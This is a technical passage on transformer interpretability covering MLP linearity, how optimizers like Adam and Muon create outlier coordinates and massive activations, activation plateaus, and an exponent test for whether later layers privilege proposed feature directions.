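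Some neurons don't constrain the directions they read. If a ReLU neuron is off for every input that occurs, we can change its reading direction in any way that keeps it off. If it is always on, it reads linearly, and we can mix its reading direction with those of other neurons that are always on. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) points out that a neuron's reading direction is completely arbitrary if all its output weights are zero.

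With GELU, these distinctions are a matter of degree. If a neuron's input always stays above 4, its second derivative has a magnitude below 0.002. In principle, one could still identify the reading direction from this curvature, but a linear description of the neuron would be almost exact.

### How close trained blocks are to linear

If a layer is nearly linear on ordinary text, its kinks have little effect, and many sets of reading directions would describe it almost equally well. Early measurements of linearity seemed to conflict. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that linear approximations left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained in BERT, an older language model. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) used the best linear map to predict each layer's activation vectors from those of the previous layer. The fit scored about 0.99 out of 1 in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models.

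Most of that score comes from the skip connection. If a block adds an unpredictable vector one tenth as long as the stream, the stream after the block is still 99% predictable from the stream before it. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the stream and scored only what each block added, the linearity score fell considerably.

For each MLP on its own, Whipp computed the affine map that best predicts its output from its input, then measured the share of variance, R², that the map explains on held-out text. R² ranged from 0.22 in the ninth block to 0.996 in the third in GPT-2, from 0.45 to 0.99 in Pythia-160m, and from 0.37 to 0.98 in Llama-160m. The activation function doesn't explain these differences. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use GELU and have the same width and depth, but R² in the second block is 0.95 for one and 0.45 for the other. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama, which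 has 1.1 billion parameters, R² was only 0.04 to 0.07.

A high R² can also come from a single direction. In the GPT-2 block with an R² of 0.996, the median R² for individual output coordinates was only 0.16. One coordinate with enormous variance was almost perfectly linear and dominated the average. This probably explains why *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) obtained an R² of about 0.95 for GPT-2 blocks at every depth. Salfati scored whole blocks, including attention, and found that two of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the stream's variance at one point in GPT-2.

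Whipp also tested whether a simple quadratic function explains what the linear map misses. Adding a quadratic term of rank 16 typically raised R² by less than 0.01 and never by more than 0.13. This is mildly encouraging, because a simple quadratic remainder would reveal less about individual reading directions. But a layer with thousands of neurons could have a quadratic part of much higher rank, which this test would largely miss.

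Another way to measure the importance of the nonlinearity is to remove it. Balogh replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear approximation and recorded the increase in perplexity:

| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
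| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, where the linear replacement severely damaged the model's performance. Balogh also trained a simple classifier to choose between the MLP and its linear replacement for each token. In GPT-2 models, it could send 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear version of a layer while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Whether a token needed the real MLP depended on its context, and a list of such tokens compiled from one set of texts was useless for another. Kinks that matter on only a minority of inputs can still determine reading directions, but a researcher has to find those inputs.

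Larger models can tolerate some linear replacements too. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev and Ali (2025) removed up to a quarter of each of several large language models, replacing the removed blocks with linear maps, and kept about 90% of the original performance. Salfati found that R² in Mistral 7B rises from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last, and that replacing the last block with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71.

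These approximations hold only for the activations that a block normally receives. When Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the blocks after it. A good linear fit can also miss something that later layers depend on. The linear fit to the first MLP of Llama-160m has an R² of 0.96, yet when Whipp replaced the MLP with it, perplexity rose by 76 from about 41.

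## Why trained networks favour particular coordinates

Tim Dettmers, who works on quantization, found a few coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. We would not expect such outliers in the residual stream, because the architecture permits any rotation of it. A random feature direction of length 1 typically contributes about 1/√d to each coordinate, or 0.028 when d is 1,280, so a strong feature should make many coordinates slightly larger rather than one enormous. Elhage and colleagues investigated these outliers in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, and their experiments point to training as the cause.

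### Outliers and kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues called a coordinate of their 200-million-parameter model an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, and the number grew with depth.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis. For an activation vector whose entries xᵢ have the mean μ,

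kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

Kurtosis is very sensitive to large entries because it uses their fourth powers. Suppose 1,279 of a vector's 1,280 entries look like samples from a standard Gaussian and the last one is 20. The average square is about (1,279 + 400)/1,280 = 1.31, and the average fourth power is about (3·1,279 + 160,000)/1,280 = 128. The kurtosis is then about 128/1.31² ≈ 74, compared with 3 if the last entry were also Gaussian.

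If feature directions were random, the activation vector would have Gaussian entries and so a kurtosis of 3. Randomly rotating the example also gives a kurtosis of about 3, because it spreads the value of 20 over all the coordinates and adds only about 0.56 to each. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in the trained model, and almost exactly 3 after applying a fixed random rotation to the same activations. This shows that some coordinates are unusual, but not that each has its own meaning, since a single outlier in the example produces a kurtosis of 74.

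### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

LayerNorm depends on the coordinates, but it does not seem to be why trained networks favour particular ones. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reached the same conclusion with models of 130 million parameters. Outliers appeared with every type of normalization they tried, and kurtosis was highest with a version that had no learned gains.

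Rounding was another possible explanation. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein speculated that a network might give its large features their own coordinates, which would preserve the precision of the small ones. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model, its loss hardly changed, so rounding does not make the axes important when the model runs.

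Rounding could still affect the gradients during training. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, every layer read Rx instead of x and multiplied its output by Rᵀ before adding it to the stream, with the same R throughout. In the second, each read and each write used a different rotation. Both models learned about as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3.

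The two models differed in what the layers received. With the shared rotation, the vectors Rx had tails as heavy as those of the original model's stream. This agrees with the algebra, since in exact arithmetic Rx would develop just as an ordinary transformer's stream does. Only rounding, which acts on x, could have changed this, and it evidently didn't. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, regardless of the stream's coordinates.

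With independent rotations, the layers shared no coordinates, and the vectors entering the MLPs had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in the early layers. A single layer can apparently produce a small effect, but large outliers build up only when many layers read and write in the same coordinates.

These results also show that a model with outliers can still be rotated, contrary to the common misreading that it depends on its axes. Rotating the finished model removes the outliers and leaves its output the same apart from rounding. Ashkboos and colleagues use this to store language models in four bits. Deleting the outliers instead discards part of the activation vector and can make the model worse.

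### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

After ruling out these causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer, though they did not claim to have proved it.

To see why plain gradient descent is an unlikely cause, let w be the list of weights, g the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate. Each step replaces w with w − ηg. If we store the weights in rotated coordinates, as Rw, the gradient becomes Rg, and the step gives

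Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg).

This is the ordinary result, rotated. The same holds for every later step, so the whole training run is the same in the new coordinates. Momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, doesn't change this, because the average rotates too.

Adam instead updates each weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η mᵢ/(√vᵢ + ε),

where mᵢ is a running average of that weight's gradient, vᵢ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. The division uses a different number for each weight, so it does not commute with rotations. For example, suppose the first gradient is (3, 1). Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of (3, 1), but Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size and subtracts a multiple of (1, 1). If we first rotate the weights with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the gradient becomes (1, 3), and Adam again subtracts a multiple of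 (1, 1). Rotated back to the original coordinates, that step is (1.4, −0.2). The loss is the same function in both cases, but Adam moves in a different direction because we stored the weights differently.

This affects the residual stream because row i of every output matrix holds the weights that write to coordinate i. Adam keeps separate averages for each of these weights, but it keeps none for a direction that mixes several coordinates. Adam can also greatly amplify a small but persistent gradient. If a weight's gradient is always 0.0001, the ratio of mᵢ to √vᵢ is 1, the same as for a weight whose gradient is always 1. Gradient descent would move the first weight 10,000 times less than the second.

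McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured this amplification in Pythia-410m. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, so an outlier can last only if the gradient keeps pushing up the weights that produce it. Before Adam's rescaling, this push was about 0.0001 per unit of weight, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After rescaling, it exceeded the decay for the largest coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam's rescaling can therefore sustain outliers that raw gradients could not. It does not explain why some large coordinates persist and others fade, because the push was similar for both.

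Adam also learns faster in some coordinate systems than in others. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, rotated each gradient, let Adam compute its step and then rotated the step back. Randomly rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer. Rotations that mixed each neuron's incoming weights only with one another harmed neither model and slightly improved GPT-2.

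The slowdown is compatible with the finding that transformers train equally well with a rotated stream, because rotating the stream mixes only weights that feed the same unit or come from the same unit, whereas the harmful rotation also mixed weights from different layers. GPT-2 learned faster than it did in the standard coordinates when Maes and colleagues ran Adam in coordinates taken from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient, recomputed every 200 steps. In the published version, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) add that the closeness of Adam's update to an orthogonal matrix is a promising predictor of how well Adam does in a given basis.

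### Training without Adam

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without Adam. In a transformer of 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model. This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, but outliers in larger models might have other causes as well.

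He et al. weakened Adam's rescaling by raising ε. When ε is much larger than √vᵢ, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same amount, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower.

They also tried SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients, and a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. The table shows the results for models with 125 million parameters. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row returns ε to its original value. This version of kurtosis first averages the size of each coordinate over many inputs. Its minimum is therefore 1, when all coordinates are equally large, and its values are not comparable with the baseline of 3.

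| Training setup | Standard block | Block without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and dropout | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Larger ε | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 1.2 |

Both the optimizer and the normalization matter, even though normalization can have this effect without favouring any coordinate. A possible explanation is that normalization allows activations to become large and Adam determines their directions. As McClendon and colleagues point out, the output of a layer that normalizes its input is largely unaffected by the input's length, but the gradient passed back through the normalization shrinks as that length grows. Training may therefore favour long activation vectors at positions that collect large gradients. This would explain why activations become very large along some direction,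 but not why that direction is a coordinate axis.

### Muon and other matrix optimizers

Newer optimizers treat each weight matrix as a whole. In Muon, the best known, the step for a matrix is UVᵀ, where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix's averaged gradient. If we rotate the stream by Q, the gradient of an output matrix becomes QG = (QU)ΣVᵀ, and Muon's step becomes QUVᵀ. The step rotates with the stream, as in gradient descent, so Muon by itself gives the stream no preferred axes. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a variant of Muon was used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

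People who train with Muon usually still use Adam for the embeddings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and made two changes to the architecture. They used a normalization with a single gain, and they added one learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream and another before the unembedding. These matrices can be merged into the embeddings after training.

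| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, one of the two changes | 66.69 or 703.23 | 41.8 or 40.0 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 41.4 |

Switching most of the network to Muon hardly reduced the outliers, so Adam's effect on the hidden layers cannot be their only source. The full recipe removed every obvious reference to the stream's coordinates. Adam still favoured the axes of the embedding table, but the learned matrix separated those axes from the stream's. Excess kurtosis then fell almost exactly to zero, the Gaussian value, as the symmetry argument predicts. It stayed near zero when Park and colleagues trained a model on a trillion tokens.

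*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that one has to separate the optimizer's contribution from the architecture's. The experiments suggest that either can be enough to produce outliers. Elhage and colleagues still found outliers after removing the separate gains but keeping Adam. Park and colleagues kept the separate gains and used Muon throughout, and kurtosis was still 361.

The evidence on other matrix optimizers is mixed. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimizers on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon produced the smallest outliers and Shampoo, another matrix optimizer, produced the largest, as measured by the ratio of the largest activation to the median. By contrast, He and colleagues had found that a method closely related to Shampoo greatly reduced outliers. The results may differ because the studies measured activations in different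 places. Vlassis and colleagues measured the input to the network's last matrix, whereas He and colleagues measured the stream at several depths and noted that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers.

Accuracy after quantization is an unreliable substitute for measuring outliers. When Vlassis and colleagues rounded their 760-million-parameter models to four bits, accuracy was 59.3% with Shampoo and 50.0% with Muon, although all the models had started from the same loss. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, reported that Muon makes fine-tuned models easier to quantize, but according to a correction notice, their software had used AdamW on both sides of the comparison.

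*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in simplified form, Muon and SOAP both take an Adam-like step in rotated coordinates that the gradient determines. The paper's own method chooses the rotation differently and can also train the embeddings. It reached the same loss about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in models with up to 8 billion active parameters. Fast training therefore doesn't require an optimizer that favours the stream's own coordinates.

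### Dropout

Dropout can also privilege the axes, because it sets individual coordinates to zero at random. At a dropout rate of 50%, a feature that lies along one axis stays intact half the time. A feature spread over two coordinates stays intact only a quarter of the time, although part of it remains if only one coordinate is dropped.

In small autoencoders that store sparse features in a few dimensions, the effect of dropout on the learned directions depends on the dropout rate. Without dropout, the directions have no preferred orientation. At low rates they tend to avoid the coordinate axes, and above about 50% they tend to align with the axes. The effect is weak or absent when the features are dense.

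In He and colleagues' experiment, removing dropout from the standard block increased kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7, which is evidence against dropout causing the outliers in language models. Dropout may have kept the outliers smaller by spreading information over several coordinates, as happened in the autoencoders at low dropout rates, but the experiment did not test this.

### What the outlier axes represent

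If the architecture picked out particular coordinates, different training runs should produce outliers in the same places. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds, looking at the token with the largest activations, which is usually the first in the text and also attracts a large share of attention. Its three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the set of three was settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and its share of the token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000.

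Such extreme values on a few tokens, called massive activations, have a function. When McClendon and colleagues removed the top three coordinates together at step 16,000, attention from other positions to this token fell by 0.08. Removing any one alone reduced it by at most 0.015, so the coordinates partly duplicate one another.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these activations arise in Llama 2 7B. An early MLP layer creates them, the stream carries them through most of the network, and a late layer cancels them. On the affected tokens, the gate in the early layer is almost linear, so each output coordinate is roughly a quadratic function of the normalized input x. For the outlier coordinates, one eigenvector dominates this function, and it is nearly the same eigenvector s for all of them. The layer therefore adds approximately

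λₖ(s·x)²

to outlier coordinate k, where λₖ is a constant. The outlier coordinates rise together in fixed proportions, so they amount to one direction in the stream, the vector with entries λₖ. Counting each coordinate as a separate feature would be a mistake.

The network also works without such large activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalization, without harming the model's predictions, and some tokens still attracted a large share of attention. Park and colleagues' model without outliers also had such tokens, but the large values in their queries and keys were spread over many coordinates. Training can therefore privilege axes that the computation does not require.

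Outlier axes are also far too few to serve as a dictionary of features. Even if all 60 outlier coordinates in a layer of the 200-million-parameter model represented separate features, they would make up less than 1% of a dictionary with eight entries per dimension.

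## Whether later layers respond specially to proposed feature directions

Training can favour a few coordinate axes, but we can infer little from this about the thousands of directions that researchers propose as features. The response criterion tests those directions more directly. A push along a feature direction should change the later activations by a different amount from an equally large push along a control direction. This test works for any set of directions, including an overcomplete dictionary.

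### Why a feature direction should stand out

A network that only stores features in superposition can tolerate some interference, but one that also computes with them has to stop the interference from building up. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer MLP that computes the logical AND of every pair from a list of features, with a small error. If one layer of a network that computes in superposition passed interference on, the next layer would compute with it as if it were signal and add its own errors. The network therefore has to suppress faint signals and keep strong ones, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call feature-specific error correction.

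Suppose a stream of 1,024 dimensions has 8,192 features in random directions, and a later layer has one neuron per feature that ignores any value below 0.5. A push along an inactive feature has an effect once its length reaches 0.5. A push along an even mixture of two perpendicular features contributes 1/√2 of its length to each, so it must reach 0.71. A push in a random direction contributes at most about 12% of its length to any feature, so it must reach about 4. Small pushes should therefore have little effect in any direction, but pushes along features should start to have an effect at shorter lengths than pushes in other directions.

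### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, found that small changes to activations have little effect. They turned activation vectors near the start of GPT-2 towards random directions while keeping their length constant. If the vector came from real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Researchers call this flat region an activation plateau. There was no plateau around artificial vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

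The plateaus seem to come from the MLP layers. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and moved gradually from one text's activation vector to the other's in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output for most of the way and then switched abruptly. The switch became sharper with every layer. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without LayerNorm. Near the switch, the MLPs became more sensitive to their inputs, and more neurons changed sign per unit of distance.

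This fits the earlier result that an MLP bends at its neurons' thresholds, but a plateau can contain thresholds. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the stable regions are much larger than the regions in which a network's MLPs are exactly linear.

Plateaus alone are weak evidence for computation in superposition. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text and represents features linearly should show them. Heimersheim agreed that the results do not require this theory, but replied that something must correct the errors. That mechanism need not distinguish individual features. For example, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that in five of seven model families, layers correct part of the preceding layer's output within a small subspace.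 Damping a whole subspace would not single out any direction inside it.

### Early tests of sparse autoencoders

The first comparisons between directions used misleading controls. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that pushing an activation vector towards another real one changed the output sooner than pushing it towards an artificial one. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that a push towards another vector also subtracts the original, which itself has a large effect. When they used the difference between two unrelated vectors instead, real and artificial vectors gave almost the same result. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in it.

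Better controls also removed most of an anomaly in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Replacing an activation vector with its SAE reconstruction had changed GPT-2's predictions much more than adding a random error of the same length, which suggested that SAEs discarded something especially important. However, the random errors were drawn uniformly from all directions, while activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead compared reconstruction errors with differences between activation vectors and found them generally about equally harmful, although this varied between layers. The reconstruction errors are also not random, since about half of the error vector is a linear function of the activation vector, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

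Pushes along single SAE entries had more effect than pushes in uniformly random directions, but they beat the better control only for some SAEs. Entries from sparser SAEs had larger effects. Lee and Heimersheim also found that entries from end-to-end SAEs had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output and not just its activations, so one might expect them to find the directions that matter most to later layers.

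Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested combinations of SAE entries. They made synthetic vectors by replacing each entry active in a real activation vector with another that was active about as often, keeping the coefficients. They then pushed real vectors towards the synthetic ones and recorded the length of the push at which later activations changed fastest. This length averaged 24.8, compared with 20.6 for pushes towards real vectors and 26.2 for pushes towards Gaussian ones. When the replacements also preserved the angles between the strongest entry and the others, the average fell to 21.7. But neither kind of synthetic vector had plateaus as flat as those around real vectors. GPT-2's later layers therefore respond differently to an arbitrary collection of SAE entries than to a real activation, even if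 the coefficients are realistic.

Later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a strong response is easy to find. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that perturbations of the same length can differ a thousandfold in their effect on a model's loss. A strong response does not show that a direction is a feature, because a mixture of two sensitive directions will often be sensitive too.

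### Comparing directions with their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's test, published in June 2026, addresses this by comparing directions with mixtures of them. They turn an activation vector x through an angle α towards a direction u, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to x:

x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · ‖x‖ · u.

This keeps the length of x constant, so the response cannot come from a change in length. They apply it at the last token of each of 30 short web texts, usually at layer 2, and measure how far the activation vector at the second-to-last layer moves. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which the median distance over the 30 texts exceeds a threshold.

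For each pair of directions, they first make the two perpendicular to x and to each other, giving u₁ and u₂. They then measure the plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂ along each direction and the angle α(φ) for mixtures cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, with φ between 0° and 90°. Finally, they fit the power p in

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p reflects only how the mixtures compare with them. Suppose both directions break the plateau at 30°. An even mixture then also breaks it at 30° if p = 2, and at 34° if p = 3. If each direction has its own hard threshold, as in the example with 8,192 features, p is infinite and the mixture breaks the plateau at 45°. A quadratic response (p = 2) cannot single out an overcomplete set, so the theory requires p > 2.

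The researchers tested three kinds of candidate features. The first was contrastive directions. Each is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, covering 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The second was the 33 most active entries of an SAE that has about 16,000. The third was directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. As controls, they used principal components, uniformly random directions and "random differences", which they made like contrastive directions but from unrelated texts. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

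| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE entries | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The formula fits well, with a typical error below 2%. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. Contrastive directions also gave p above 2 in five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families.

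The result also held when the researchers varied the method. They added the perturbation without keeping the length constant, moved it to layers 5, 10 and 20 and to other token positions, and measured the response at earlier layers. They also measured the response by cosine distance and by the change in output probabilities, halved and doubled the threshold, and replaced the web text with English and Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. For contrastive directions, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation.

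### A small network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also applied the method to a small artificial network. Its input has one coordinate per feature, with two features active and noise added to every coordinate. The network's task is to remove the noise using 1,024 neurons. There are 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so each neuron has to handle many of them.

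Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one example, the plateau ended at lengths of 4.1 and 4.3 along two features, 4.7 along their mixture and 5.9 along a random direction. When the test directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The researchers conclude that a p of 2.3 in a language model may be a lower bound, because contrastive directions probably match the true features only roughly.

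This shows that the method can detect error correction, but the network was designed to perform it. Its weights are random, and the researchers adjusted only two scale factors. Its activation function, the cube of tanh, strongly suppresses small inputs. The input also has as many dimensions as there are features, so the features are perpendicular in the space the researchers perturb. They are in superposition only in the neurons. The experiment therefore does not show that the method can recognize an overcomplete set of directions in the space it perturbs, which is what superposition would create in the residual stream.

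### How much an exponent of 2.3 implies

An exponent of 2.3 is a small departure from a quadratic response. If two directions each break the plateau at 30°, an even mixture of them does so at 31.5°. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 perpendicular features, the mixture would need a push about 35% larger than a single feature needs. With hard thresholds, it would need a push ten times as large as a single feature needs. A network with this exponent would therefore suppress widely spread interference only weakly.

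Another reason to think the true exponent is higher, besides imperfect directions, is that the fit assumes other features contribute almost nothing to the response. The perturbation has only a small component along each of them, but when p is close to 2, thousands of small contributions can add up. Suppose a stream of 4,096 dimensions has eight equally sensitive features per dimension, in random directions, and the true value of p is 2.6. A perturbation of length 1 along one feature contributes 1 through that feature and about 0.85 through all the others together. The 0.85 is nearly the same for a mixture of feature directions, so the measured exponent would be only about 2.3. A measured exponent of 2.3 is therefore compatible with stronger error correction, but this calculation is not evidence for it.

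The controls are also less informative than they look. A mixture of two random perpendicular directions is itself a random direction, so p should be close to 2 in any network. It should also be close to 2 for the random differences, because a mixture of two of them has nearly the same distribution as either one. These controls confirm that the fitting procedure is not biased, but only the principal components could easily have produced a different value of p.

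MELBO directions have the opposite problem, because the method searches for peaks in the response, so mixtures of its directions should tend to have less effect. An exponent above 2 suggests that the response has several peaks, which a quadratic response would not have, but it doesn't show that any of them is a feature. The confidence interval for the exponent of these directions also barely excludes 2.

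### Saturation, thresholds and signs

Saturation is unlikely to explain values of p above 2. If the response levels off as a function of some overall measure of the perturbation's size, saturation changes how quickly the response reaches the threshold but not how directions compare with their mixtures. Saturation could affect p if each direction had a separate effect. Suppose two directions change perpendicular parts of the later activations, and each change grows as the q-th power of the push. The squared distance is then the sum of two terms, each growing as the power 2q of its push, so p = 2q. A response that is levelling off has q below 1, which makes p less than 2.

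The same calculation can explain 2.3 by assuming only that the later layers process two properties separately and that each effect grows slightly faster than the push, with q = 1.15. Thresholds in ordinary neurons could produce this in a network with no more features than dimensions, so the result does not show that the network computes in superposition.

The choice of threshold is more open to doubt. The researchers first used one threshold for all directions in each kind of test, based on the response to random directions. They abandoned it because sensitivities differed by a factor of up to 70 when they measured output probabilities, so the weakest directions never reached the threshold and the strongest crossed it almost at once. They now set the threshold separately for each pair, at half the highest response along the less responsive direction. Doubling it puts it at the peak of that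 direction's curve, and p still exceeds 2. The result therefore holds for different thresholds of this kind, but the directions cannot all be compared at a common threshold.

The signs of the directions are a more serious concern, because the test only adds u₁ and u₂ and never subtracts one from the other. Even if the response is exactly quadratic, the changes that the two directions cause in later layers may partly cancel. If those changes have a cosine of −0.09, an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger, the same increase as when p = 2.3. For random directions and principal components, whose signs are arbitrary, these effects should average out. But contrastive directions and SAE entries have meaningful signs, such as "from English towards French", so their effects could cancel more often than they reinforce each other.

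The published results do not show that this happens, and effects that reinforced each other would lower p instead. Reversing one direction in each pair would be a simple test. If p is really 2.3, it should stay about the same, whereas a cosine of −0.09 would become 0.09 and lower the fitted value to about 1.8. The robustness checks do not include this test.

### From a few dozen directions to a dictionary

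The SAE results cover 33 entries out of about 16,000, in one layer of one model. Because the researchers chose the most active entries, rarer ones may behave differently. *Finding features in transformers*, an earlier report from the same project, found that SAE directions usually needed about as large a push as random directions to leave the plateau, while contrastive directions needed a much smaller one. The two results are compatible because p compares each direction with its mixtures, not with random directions. An SAE entry could have an exponent above 2 and still have little effect. The researchers also chose entries differently in the earlier report, taking the ones most active on each prompt.

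The 33 contrastive directions cannot show that later layers privilege an overcomplete set, because all 33 could be perpendicular in a stream with thousands of dimensions. The test also uses only nearly perpendicular pairs, those with a cosine below 0.1, since making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them. This left 318 of the 528 possible pairs.

The responses also vary between inputs. In the main example, the wealth and gender directions each had more effect than the typical random direction on most of the 30 texts, though the share fell as low as 63% at some angles. A direction can therefore be privileged in the median response but not on every input.

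### Choosing between two dictionaries

An exponent above 2 does not show that a direction represents a single feature. Recall the model that represents coloured shapes, and suppose its later layers respond to the four perpendicular features blue, red, square and circle, all equally sensitive. A rival dictionary has entries for whole objects, such as

u₁ = (blue + square)/√2 and u₂ = (red + circle)/√2.

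A mixture cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂ has components of cos φ/√2 along two of the features and sin φ/√2 along the other two. Its response therefore depends on

2(cos φ/√2)ᵖ + 2(sin φ/√2)ᵖ = 2^(1 − p/2) × (cosᵖ φ + sinᵖ φ).

The factor in front does not depend on φ, so the test returns exactly the same p for "blue square" and "red circle" as for the true features. The exponent is lower when the two directions share features. Random directions overlap with every feature, so their exponent is 2, but this is not the case for two mixtures with no features in common.

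This may explain why searching for directions with a high exponent has not worked. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions this way that did not otherwise behave like features, so they regard an exponent above 2 as necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. Contrastive directions could themselves be mixtures of features. For example, the direction from English to French might combine features for vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and still have a high exponent when paired with the direction for wealth.

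The method could still help us choose between the two dictionaries if we applied it to "blue" and "square". An exponent above 2 would mean that a push towards "blue square" has less effect than an equal push towards either property, which would favour separate features for colour and shape. An exponent below 2 would favour features for whole objects. To use this test, we must know which entries of one dictionary combine to make an entry of the other, and the entries being combined must be nearly perpendicular.

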